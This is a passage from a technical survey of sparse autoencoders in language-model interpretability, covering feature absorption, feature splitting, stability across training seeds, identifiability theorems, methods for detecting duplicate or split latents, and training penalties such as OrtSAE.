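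The paper also casts doubt on whether absorption needs a hierarchy. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents it identified was nested within its general latent. This partly follows from the definition, because the general latent doesn't fire on absorbed tokens. A more informative result is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire don't start with the letter. In the toy models, the specific feature always or nearly always implies the general one, whereas "st anywhere" and "S near the start" only overlap. A hierarchy is therefore enough to cause absorption but doesn't seem to be necessary.

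The mechanism can also differ from that in the toy models. In the L1 toy model, the encoder itself switches off the general latent. In the TopK SAEs for Gemma, the general latent usually still had a positive value on the tokens it missed, but other latents had larger values and filled all $k$ places.

Not every gap is due to absorption, so low recall alone is a poor estimate of it. Across the 36 SAEs, other latents had absorbed only 19 per cent of the tokens that the letter latents missed. In some cases, the model itself encoded the letter weakly. Of 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-" that the probe classified correctly but the latent missed, only one was absorbed.

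In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compare latents with one another instead of with a human label, using SAEs trained on visual data. If the "tennis racket" latent is active on an image, the "tennis" latent should be too. In hard absorption, the general latent doesn't fire at all. In soft absorption, it gets weaker as the specific latent gets stronger, which is visible in the rank correlation between their activations.

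Grandien and colleagues found both forms, so absorption isn't limited to language models or to tests that use a probe. Their method needs a graph of which latents are general and which are specific. If that graph is based on how often latents fire together, it will leave out pairs with complete absorption, because the two latents in such a pair never fire together.

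## Whether there is one correct set of features

Calling a split or a gap an error implies that the language model has features of its own, which a better dictionary would recover. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its members breaks down into simpler ones. Feature splitting gives a reason to doubt that SAEs find such a set:

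1. If a model had one set of basic features, a wider dictionary would keep those that a narrower one had found and add the missing ones.
2. Wider dictionaries instead replace latents with finer ones.
3. So either the model has no such set, or SAEs don't find it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is only partly true and the first is false for the usual training losses.

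### What wider dictionaries keep and replace

Leask and colleagues tested the second premise on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They "stitched" latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. They call a latent a novel latent if the error falls, which means it carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, which means the narrow dictionary already had the information and the sum now includes it twice.

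"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" classifies latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, because testing every combination of latents would take too long. A latent in the wider dictionary counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower one is below 0.7. For two SAEs from Gemma Scope, the best threshold was 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest counterparts in the narrowest dictionary was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the narrowest dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. The narrowest dictionary's error therefore came partly from being incomplete, and not only from latents that were too coarse.

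The remaining 879 latents overlap with latents already in the narrow dictionary, so adding them makes the reconstruction worse. Leask and colleagues instead linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold, then swapped each linked group from the narrow dictionary for its counterparts from the wide one. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, as we would expect if the sparsity penalty drives splitting. By alternately adding and swapping latents, the researchers moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps.

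If the wider dictionary had kept all 768 latents and added 768 more, it would have had 768 novel latents. It had 657, so at least 111 latents go beyond a one-for-one replacement of the original ones. By this count, the first doubling mostly kept latents and added new ones. But 111 is a minimum, because a latent can keep its direction and still lose some of its cases to absorption.

Some wide latents also had high cosine similarity with several narrow ones, which a simple split would not produce. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents are composites, like the "red triangle" latent described earlier. In their example, a narrow dictionary represents three colours and three shapes with six basic latents, while a wider one uses nine composites.

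### Finest features or composites

The fine latents may be the model's real features, with each coarse latent summarising a cluster of them, as Bricken and colleagues conjecture. If so, splitting should stop once the dictionary is wide enough, and each fine latent should have effects that its neighbours lack. Alternatively, the fine latents may be composites of a smaller number of basic features. In that case, their directions should be sums of a few shared directions, and the number of possible latents should grow with the number of combinations of basic features.

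Features kept splitting as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew, and the last doubling in size still reduced the reconstruction error from 1.21 to 1.14. This is only weak evidence against the first interpretation, because the model could have far more than 98,304 features.

To look for composites, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE, in this case the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with an average of four active for each direction, and it explained 55 per cent of the variance. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

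Many of the decompositions make sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

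These results show that fine latents share components, which fits the composite interpretation. But a model could also have a separate Einstein feature whose direction lies near those of related concepts. The unexplained 45 per cent of the variance might contain whatever is specific to Einstein, or the meta-SAE might be too small. A more direct test would remove the unexplained part of the Einstein direction and check whether the model could still recall facts that don't follow from "famous German scientist". Leask and colleagues report no test of this kind.

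Splitting isn't evidence for either interpretation, because the training loss produces it either way. In the example with colours and shapes, the basic features are known by construction, yet the sparsity penalty is still lower with the nine composites. Chanin and colleagues chose the true features in their toy experiments, and the SAEs still absorbed one into another. The first premise is therefore false, because a true set can exist even if a wider dictionary doesn't keep it. Dorrell's conditions, discussed earlier, lead to the same conclusion for the L1 loss.

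The same objection limits what we can conclude from the meta-SAE. If the loss produces a composite Einstein latent, we can't tell from its presence in the dictionary whether the model has a composite Einstein feature too. The evidence supports the narrower claim that SAEs trained with these losses have no width at which they return a complete list of atomic features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several widths for each task. When they used a single latent to predict labels such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of width on accuracy differed between datasets.

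### What changes with the random seed

Even at a fixed width, an SAE's latents depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired their latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

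Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make agreement between runs a goal, and that good training choices can achieve it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run. The results look contradictory at first:

| Source | SAE | Measure | Result |
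|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, pairs of equal width | Share of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Share of latents that count as shared | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Share of latents that count as shared | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents, TopK | Average cosine after pairing | 0.80 |
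| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents, TopK | Share of latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | 52% |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. The 0.80 figure is an average cosine, so it doesn't mean that runs share 80 per cent of their latents. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Width matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found that runs overlap less as dictionaries get wider.

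Studies disagree on how the activation rule affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who found 76 to 81 per cent of latents stable under L1. Song and colleagues found the opposite, partly because their L1 dictionaries contained many rarely active latents that matched poorly. Rare latents also matched less well in their TopK dictionary, where average agreement rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

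Latents that appear in only one run can be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with nine different seeds and found that about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any other run. One of these unmatched latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A single run therefore misses some interpretable latents.

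Song and colleagues reply that researchers can reuse an interpretation only if the latent reappears in other runs, and that a canonical set would have to be reproducible anyway. Both points are sound, but agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are correct. If the loss is lowest with full absorption, every run could converge on the same absorbed latents. SAEs that are more consistent between runs can also explain less of the variance. In Gerasimov and colleagues' work, L1 SAEs explained 83 per cent and TopK SAEs explained 89 per cent at about the same sparsity.

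Song and colleagues trained SAEs with surplus width, using 160 latents for data generated from 80 known features. Average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 between runs. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to "selection ambiguity", since several latents can match one true feature about equally well. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160.

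In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of latents were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent of runs. Removing these latents affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. About 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

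The individual directions changed from run to run, but they spanned much the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 80 in general positions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. The SAEs found the plane each time but divided it up differently. This shows that crowded features can cause instability, but the unstable latents in GPT-2 are spread over several hundred dimensions, so crowding may not explain all of them.

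The stable latents seem to depend on what the model has learned. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A dictionary may therefore be only partly reproducible. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features.

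### When data determine the factors

Different runs might disagree because training is imperfect or because the data don't determine a single answer. Identifiability theorems address the second possibility. The worst case is nonlinear mixing, which VAE decoders allow. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we convert each value to the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (0.82, 0.82), and (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.18, 0.82). The new factors are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data can't distinguish them from the originals.

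The new factors are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the rotation can produce exactly the same data from them, so no amount of data is enough to tell which pair is the true one. This is the reasoning behind the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Assuming independence excludes copies, which depend on each other, but not splits such as the odd-or-even code for hue.

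SAE decoders are linear, which makes the features easier to recover. Independent component analysis (ICA) studies data of the form $x = As$, where the entries of $s$ are independent sources and the columns of $A$ are their directions. If there are no more sources than observed variables and the directions are linearly independent, the data determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is normally distributed. If two sources are normal, they can be scaled to equal variance and rotated into a different pair of independent sources that fits the data equally well.

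Superposition requires more sources than observed numbers, the "overcomplete" case. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, complete the theory for it. If no source is normal, an earlier result guarantees recovery as long as no two directions lie on the same line. If one source is normal, the data determine $A$ only if no new direction $b$ satisfies

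$$b\,b^\top = \sum_j \lambda_j\, a_j a_j^\top$$

for some numbers $\lambda_j$, where the $a_j$ are the columns of $A$. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) fail this test, because the data can't show whether a normal source points along (1, 1) or (1, 2). With randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions, recovery works for up to 294,528 sources and fails for any more.

That limit is generous, but the theorem assumes there are no copies. The number of heads in two coin tosses could be described as one source with the values 0, 1 and 2, or as two on-off sources along the same direction, and the data would be identical. Wang and Seigal exclude the second description by requiring that no two directions lie on the same line, and their definition considers only alternatives with no more sources than the original. The independence assumption also excludes hierarchies, since a "labrador"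 source can't be independent of a "dog" source. When there are more sources than observed numbers, the theorem recovers the directions but not how active each source is on a given input.

### What sparsity adds

SAEs rely on sparsity instead of independence. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and has no sparsity penalty. They prove that the true features minimise the loss if features are so rare that at most one is active at a time, they don't point in overlapping directions, and the SAE has enough latents. But they prove that this solution is unique only if the number of latents equals the number of true features.

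It is easy to see why extra width breaks uniqueness when the encoder uses ReLU. If a latent with weights $w$ contributes $w\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, two copies with weights $w/\sqrt{2}$ contribute

$$2 \cdot \frac{w}{\sqrt{2}}\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = w\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x),$$

which is exactly the same. The uniqueness theorem excludes copies by fixing the number of latents. It also assumes hierarchies away, because "dog" and "labrador" could never be active together.

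Song and colleagues adapt a theorem for inputs with up to $k$ active features. The theorem assumes that no two different sets of activations, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries, produce the same vector. If two dictionaries of equal width meet this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset, they must be the same up to order and scale. Two latents with the same direction would break the condition, since activating either gives the same vector, so the theorem again excludes both copies and partitions by assumption.

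The theorem doesn't exclude composites in the same way. When every input contains one colour and one shape at fixed strengths, six basic latents with two active reconstruct every input perfectly, and so do nine composites with one active. Each dictionary can satisfy the condition at its own value of $k$. The theorem fixes both $k$ and the width, so it doesn't cover comparisons between the two dictionaries. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For 16 latents with three active, the theorem's dataset has 940,800 examples, although in practice TopK SAEs came close to the true features with 50,000.

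These results describe the best solution but don't show that training finds it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a particular training algorithm recovers all the features if the data are sparse, non-negative combinations of them and meet further statistical conditions. The same data can be broken down into such combinations in several ways, so they first have to define which features count as identifiable.

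### Agreement between two trained SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two trained SAEs must agree with each other, leaving aside whether their features are the true ones. They first prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still encode the same input differently. If four decoder directions lie in one plane, a point in that plane can be a combination of the first two or of the last two, and both reconstruct it equally well. Measurements on Pythia-160M are consistent with this. Paired directions from two TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81, but on a typical input the latents active in both runs made up only about 40 per cent of those active in either.

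Their main theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs have nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. The most important condition is that the dictionary $D$ roughly preserves the length of activation vectors $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2, \qquad \delta < 1.$$

This must hold whenever the non-zero entries of $z$ come from the latents active on any two observed inputs. Two latents with the same direction violate it, because activations of 1 and −1 would cancel. The condition therefore excludes copies and partitions along one direction. It also excludes pairs with opposite directions, so Nelson and colleagues allow negative activations. The condition concerns the trained dictionary rather than the model's unknown features, so researchers can estimate how closely an SAE meets it.

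The theorem also requires very accurate reconstruction. If 40 latents are active, $\delta = 0.5$, and a constant that measures how varied the activations are equals 1, the error on every input of length 1 would have to be below about 0.003. The errors that Nelson and colleagues report for Pythia-160M correspond to a typical error length of about 0.4. The theorem therefore explains what helps SAEs agree but doesn't guarantee that current ones will. Nelson and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, found that one of their original assumptions was too weak, and fixed it.

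The theorem assumes that both SAEs have the same width and the same number of active latents, so it doesn't compare six basic latents with nine composites either. It also requires that, for every latent, there are two inputs that share only that active latent. If "dog" fires on every labrador, any two inputs that activate "labrador" also share "dog", and the condition fails. Surprisingly, the guarantee of agreement can therefore cover a dictionary with absorption, where "dog" doesn't fire on labradors, but not one that represents the hierarchy without gaps.

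## Finding split and duplicate units in a trained dictionary

Anyone who uses a trained dictionary needs to know which of its latents duplicate one another or split a feature between them, whether or not the model has one correct set of features. Some methods for finding these latents need only the decoder directions, and others also need a sample of text. The most demanding require running the model with latents removed or collecting labelled examples.

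### Comparing directions

The search that takes the least compute finds each latent's nearest neighbour, the other latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. These cosines need a baseline, because directions must overlap when there are more of them than dimensions. Among 24,576 random directions in a 768-dimensional layer, the average cosine with the nearest neighbour is about 0.15.

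Real dictionaries have more interference than random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculated how much interference remains under the best linear readout of 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs. All 40 had more than an equal number of random directions in the same dimension, by up to 20 per cent. SAEs trained on a model with random weights stayed within 1 per cent of the random level, so the excess reflects something the model learned. Related concepts with similar directions could cause it even in a dictionary with no duplicate units.

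The average cosine over all pairs is a poor measure of duplication. Suvorikova and colleagues use the average squared cosine to derive an upper limit on the number of close pairs. Even if the 24,576 directions are spread as evenly as possible, this limit allows an average of 63 partners per latent with a cosine of 0.7 or more.

The mean maximum cosine is more useful because it averages only the nearest-neighbour values. But it can't reveal copies when researchers use it to compare two dictionaries. If one dictionary has two copies of a latent and the other has one, each of the three latents has a perfect match in the other dictionary and scores 1. One-to-one matching would leave one copy unmatched.

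Any unweighted average also counts a rarely used latent as much as a prominent one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found more redundancy among the latents that contribute most to the total activation. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. The average duplication rate can therefore be low even when there are duplicates among the latents that researchers see most often.

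### Comparing activations

Co-activation requires running the SAE on text, but it separates cases that decoder cosine confuses. It can compare latents within one dictionary, or compare each of them with an undivided latent from another dictionary:

| Arrangement | Decoder cosine | Co-activation within the dictionary | Co-activation with an undivided latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Finds them | Finds them | Each copy matches the whole |
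| Partition | Finds it, but it looks like copies | Misses it | Finds the parts |
| Refinement | Finds it if the shared component is large | Misses it | Finds the parts |
| Joint coordinates | Misses perpendicular pairs | Gives an intermediate value | No single latent can serve as the whole |
| Absorption | Misses it if the specific component is strong | Misses it | Finds the gap and the latent that fills it |

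Cosine and co-activation also give different results in trained SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model. Only about 1 per cent of latents had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with a latent from another run, but about 30 per cent had a co-activation that high. These dictionaries had just 64 latents, 16 of them active at a time, so some co-activation is due to chance. Two independent latents that each fire at a constant strength on a quarter of tokens have a co-activation of 0.25.

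A related measure is coverage, which is how often a broader latent fires when a narrow one does. Researchers have used high coverage to match parent latents with their children, but *Tree SAE* shows that this produces false pairs. In one case, the "parent" fired on 20 per cent of tokens and had no recognisable meaning. In another, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat" and so looked like the parent of a latent for politics.

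Both examples come from SAEs that force some latents to fire only alongside an assigned parent. This may exaggerate the problem, although the paper reports similar pairs in other designs. The paper's remedy is to train a probe to recognise the inputs on which the narrow latent fires, using the latent's own firings as labels instead of human ones, and then require both decoder directions to align with the probe's direction. The politics latent fails this test.

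### Matching one latent to several

One-to-one matching fails when a latent in one dictionary corresponds to several in another. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, which moves one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost.

The mass of a latent comes from its energy, $w_j = \mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$. Since decoder directions have length one, this is the average squared length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Dividing by the total energy of each dictionary gives masses $a_j$ and $b_k$ that add up to 1. The cost of moving a unit of mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ is

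$$c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk}),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is their co-activation. Latents whose activations are proportional have a cost of 0, and latents that never fire together have a cost of 2.

A transport plan is a table whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the mass moved from $j$ to $k$. Each row must add up to $a_j$ and each column to $b_k$. The method picks the table that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, c_{jk} + \varepsilon\, D_{KL}\big(P \,\|\, a \otimes b\big),$$

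where $a \otimes b$ is the table with entries $a_j b_k$. The second term favours spreading the mass out, and it makes the plan unique. The share of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

Suppose a wide dictionary splits a parent latent into two children that carry 64 and 36 per cent of its energy. Their co-activations with the parent are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.9 finds no match, so a researcher might conclude that the wide dictionary has lost the feature. If the comparison includes only these three latents, the transport plan must assign 64 per cent of the parent's mass to one child and 36 per cent to the other to satisfy the column totals. The total cost is $0.64 \times 0.4 + 0.36 \times 0.8 \approx 0.54$, even though the children reproduce the parent exactly. A high cost between two dictionaries can therefore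 result from splitting as well as from lost information.

In absorption, one latent receives mass from two latents in the other dictionary, whereas each child in a partition receives mass only from its parent. Suppose one dictionary has complete latents for "starts with S" and "short", while in another the "short" latent has absorbed the general feature, so the general latent does not fire on "short". On the words "sand", "sun", "salt" and "short", with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, 75 per cent of the complete general latent's mass goes to the incomplete general latent and 25 per cent goes to the absorbing latent. The absorbing latent also receives all the mass of the complete "short" latent.

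These shares are reliable only when the comparison is limited to the latents involved in the split, because in a full dictionary all latents share the same total mass. Suppose each dictionary also has an unrelated latent. Its energy equals the parent's in the narrow dictionary but is only two-thirds of that in the wide one. The parent's mass is then 0.5, while the children have 0.384 and 0.216, or 0.6 in total. The children's extra 0.1 has to come from the narrow dictionary's unrelated latent, and the optimal plan sends it to the smaller child. The parent's shares become 77 and 23 per cent, although the split hasn't changed.

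The spreading term can distort the shares even more. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared each dictionary with itself, all the mass should have stayed in place. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73 to 81 per cent did for GPT-2 small and the story model TinyStories-33M, but less than 30 per cent did for Pythia-160M, so most of the apparent sharing in Pythia could come from the method.

The experiments cover 35 SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M and three larger language models. Two of the TinyStories-1M SAEs each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved 99 per cent of one latent's mass to its counterpart, but this made up only 55 per cent of the counterpart's total, so the counterpart seems to cover more. In the three larger models, the weakest latents held about 10 per cent of the energy but accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the cost, so disagreement between runs is concentrated in latents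 that add little to the reconstruction. All the comparisons are between SAEs of equal width, so they don't test whether the method recovers real splits between a narrow dictionary and a wide one.

A simpler calculation for a suspected group of children avoids the competition for mass. If the children never fire together, the sum of their squared co-activations with the parent is the fraction of the parent's energy that they can jointly reproduce. In the example, $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, so no child is missing. A sum of 0.7 would mean the list is incomplete, and a sum above 1 would mean some children fire together, as copies do.

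### Removing latents singly and together

Ablation can show whether the model uses what a group of latents adds. Researchers can remove each latent separately, remove them together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The table shows this for two latents, with the full effect of the pair set to 1:

| Latents and what the output depends on | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
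|---|---|---|
| Equal copies, output proportional to their total | 1 | 1 |
| Equal copies, half the total is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Equal copies, three-quarters of the total is needed | 2 | 1 |
| Different features, output adds them up | 1 | 1 |
| Different features, either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Partition, averaged over inputs | 1 | 1 |

A joint effect larger than the sum shows that each latent can substitute for the other, but the two may still represent different features. For example, a model might infer "France" from either "Paris" or "Eiffel Tower". A joint effect equal to the sum doesn't rule out copies either. If two latents never fire together, the joint effect equals the sum on every input, even in a nonlinear model. This comparison therefore can't detect partitions, refinements or complete absorption.

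A more specific test for copies is to remove one latent and increase the other to compensate. If they are exact copies, the activation vector stays the same. If they are near copies, any change in the model's output is due to the difference between their directions.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used ablation to compare matched latents from different training runs. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original latent's effect.

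Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. When Li shuffled an SAE's encoders but kept its decoder directions, every decoder cosine was 1, yet no pair passed. This is direct evidence that a decoder cosine of 1 doesn't guarantee a similar effect.

Li also found that a calculation at the SAE's own layer could predict most results. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the co-activation, and $r$ the typical size of the match's activation relative to the original's, the mismatch is

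$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Predicting a pass whenever this value was at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3 per cent of pairs in any setting. Li added this rule after scoring the main comparisons, but it also did better than a rule based on directions on a new sample of latents.

The child with 64 per cent of its parent's energy has $c = 1$ and $r = \rho = 0.8$, so the formula gives a mismatch of 0.36 and the child fails the test. A part of a partition needs at least 75 per cent of the parent's energy to pass. But a copy with half the original's activation has a mismatch of exactly 0.25 and passes, even though another copy may hold the other half. To allow for splits, Li also tests groups of up to eight latents, adding at each step the latent that most improves the match.

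### Scores that use labels

With labelled data, researchers can start from a concept instead of a latent. If a k-sparse probe is clearly more accurate with several latents than with one, this suggests that the dictionary splits the concept. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, Chanin reports an average accuracy of 76.3 per cent with one latent and 80.0 per cent with five, over 113 tasks. Accuracy can also rise because the label itself combines several features. Duplicate latents don't raise it, because one copy already gives the classifier all the information the others carry.

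Ablation-based scores could reveal duplicate latents, because a concept's influence disappears only when all its latents are removed. *SAEBench* introduced two such scores. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when identifying professions. It removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one profession and checks whether this harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for other professions.

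*SAEBench* applied its full set of scores to over 200 SAEs of seven designs. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction improved but absorption generally got worse. Absorption worsened only slightly in the Matryoshka design, which nests narrow dictionaries inside a wide one. SCR also got worse for most designs, and the paper suggests feature splitting as the cause. SAEs of every width received the same amount of training data, so the wide ones may have been less fully trained.

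The SCR result now looks weak. Chanin audited six of the scores by repeating them on the same SAE, following them through training, and checking them against synthetic data with 16,384 known features. With $N = 500$, SAEs that recovered the true directions better tended to get lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). With the usual $N = 10$, the correlation was 0.65, but a perfect dictionary still ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at $N = 10$ had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs recovered the true directions. Chanin recommends using neither score.

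The audit also measured how large a difference between two SAEs must be to exceed the noise of a single run, and what happens to each score when the decoder directions are shuffled among the latents:

| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Original decoder | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 tasks, five latents | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Probing, 5 tasks, five latents | 0.012 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
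| Automatic descriptions | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.031 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.04 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. The probing and description scores don't change because they depend only on when latents fire, so they don't measure whether a latent's direction is related to the concept. Shi and colleagues likewise report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

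Chanin found that the 113-task version of probing was the most reliable score overall. But on the synthetic data, probes with 16 latents were over 99 per cent accurate for almost every SAE, even though the average cosine with the true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79. A probe with that many latents can combine the pieces of a split feature, so probes with fewer latents (small $k$) are more informative about splitting. The audit did not cover the absorption score, because it measures one specific failure, not overall quality, so the evidence that absorption grows with width still depends on an unaudited score.

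### A practical procedure

Someone who has found one latent for a concept could look for the rest of its group as follows:

1. **Search by direction.** Discard dead latents, then list the closest decoder directions and compare their cosines with those in a random dictionary of the same size. This step misses latents that share a factor along perpendicular directions, as joint coordinates can, and it may also miss absorbing latents whose direction is mostly about something else.

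2. **Measure co-activation.** Include pairs with low cosines too. Latents with high values on both measures are probably copies, while close directions that never fire together suggest a split. Frequent latents produce false matches, and rare ones need a lot of text. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues where one document in 200 had a large effect, nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals held only 28 per cent of the time with 64 documents.

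3. **Compare the group with a latent from a narrower dictionary.** Add up the squared co-activations to see whether any parts are missing. The narrower latent may have gaps of its own or mix in a correlated feature, so a sum of 1 shows only that the group covers everything the narrower latent does.

4. **Ablate the latents separately and together.** A large joint effect shows that the model uses what the group adds. A small one is harder to interpret, because latents outside the group, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may still carry the concept.

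5. **Look for missed cases with labels, if there are any.** Collect inputs that contain the concept but activate no latent in the group, and check which other latents have an effect there. If the human label doesn't match a category in the model, this step will report gaps that aren't errors.

6. **Repeat the search with another training seed.** A group that appears only once may be an accident of that run. One that recurs could still be a product of the training loss.

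## Training methods that reduce splitting and duplication

Ordinary sparsity penalties favour splitting, so researchers have changed the training objective in two main ways to produce fewer split and duplicate latents. One adds a penalty for latents with similar decoder directions. The other gives general latents a separate role in the objective, so that they stay in the dictionary alongside specific ones.

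### Penalising similar directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE that depends only on the decoder. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, the term is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\right)^2,$$

where $C(i)$ is a random group of latents that contains latent $i$. The term takes each latent's closest neighbour in its group and squares their cosine. In the toy example with "starts with S" and "short", the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, which contributes 0.5 for each of the two latents. Two separate latents with perpendicular directions contribute nothing.

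Comparing all pairs of 65,536 latents would take about 2.1 billion cosines at every training step. OrtSAE reduces this to an eighth by shuffling the latents into eight groups of 8,192 and comparing them only within groups. Applying the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the weight, takes even less computation and works about as well. On this schedule, any two latents are compared once in 40 steps on average, or about 6,100 times in a run of 500 million tokens with batches of 2,048.

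The square of a cosine changes fastest at 45 degrees and has zero slope at 0 and 90 degrees, so the penalty can't separate exact copies until something else moves them slightly apart. It also doesn't penalise opposed pairs, because it uses only each latent's largest cosine, which is never −1. This is an advantage for quantities that can be positive or negative, which need two opposed latents. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead squares the inner product of every pair, so for directions of equal length it penalises an opposed pair as heavily as two copies.

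OrtSAE's penalty on cosine similarity between latents could reduce the number of latents wasted on a curved feature. If 24 latents are spaced evenly round a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Four latents at right angles can still reconstruct every point on the circle, and no two of them have a cosine similarity above zero.

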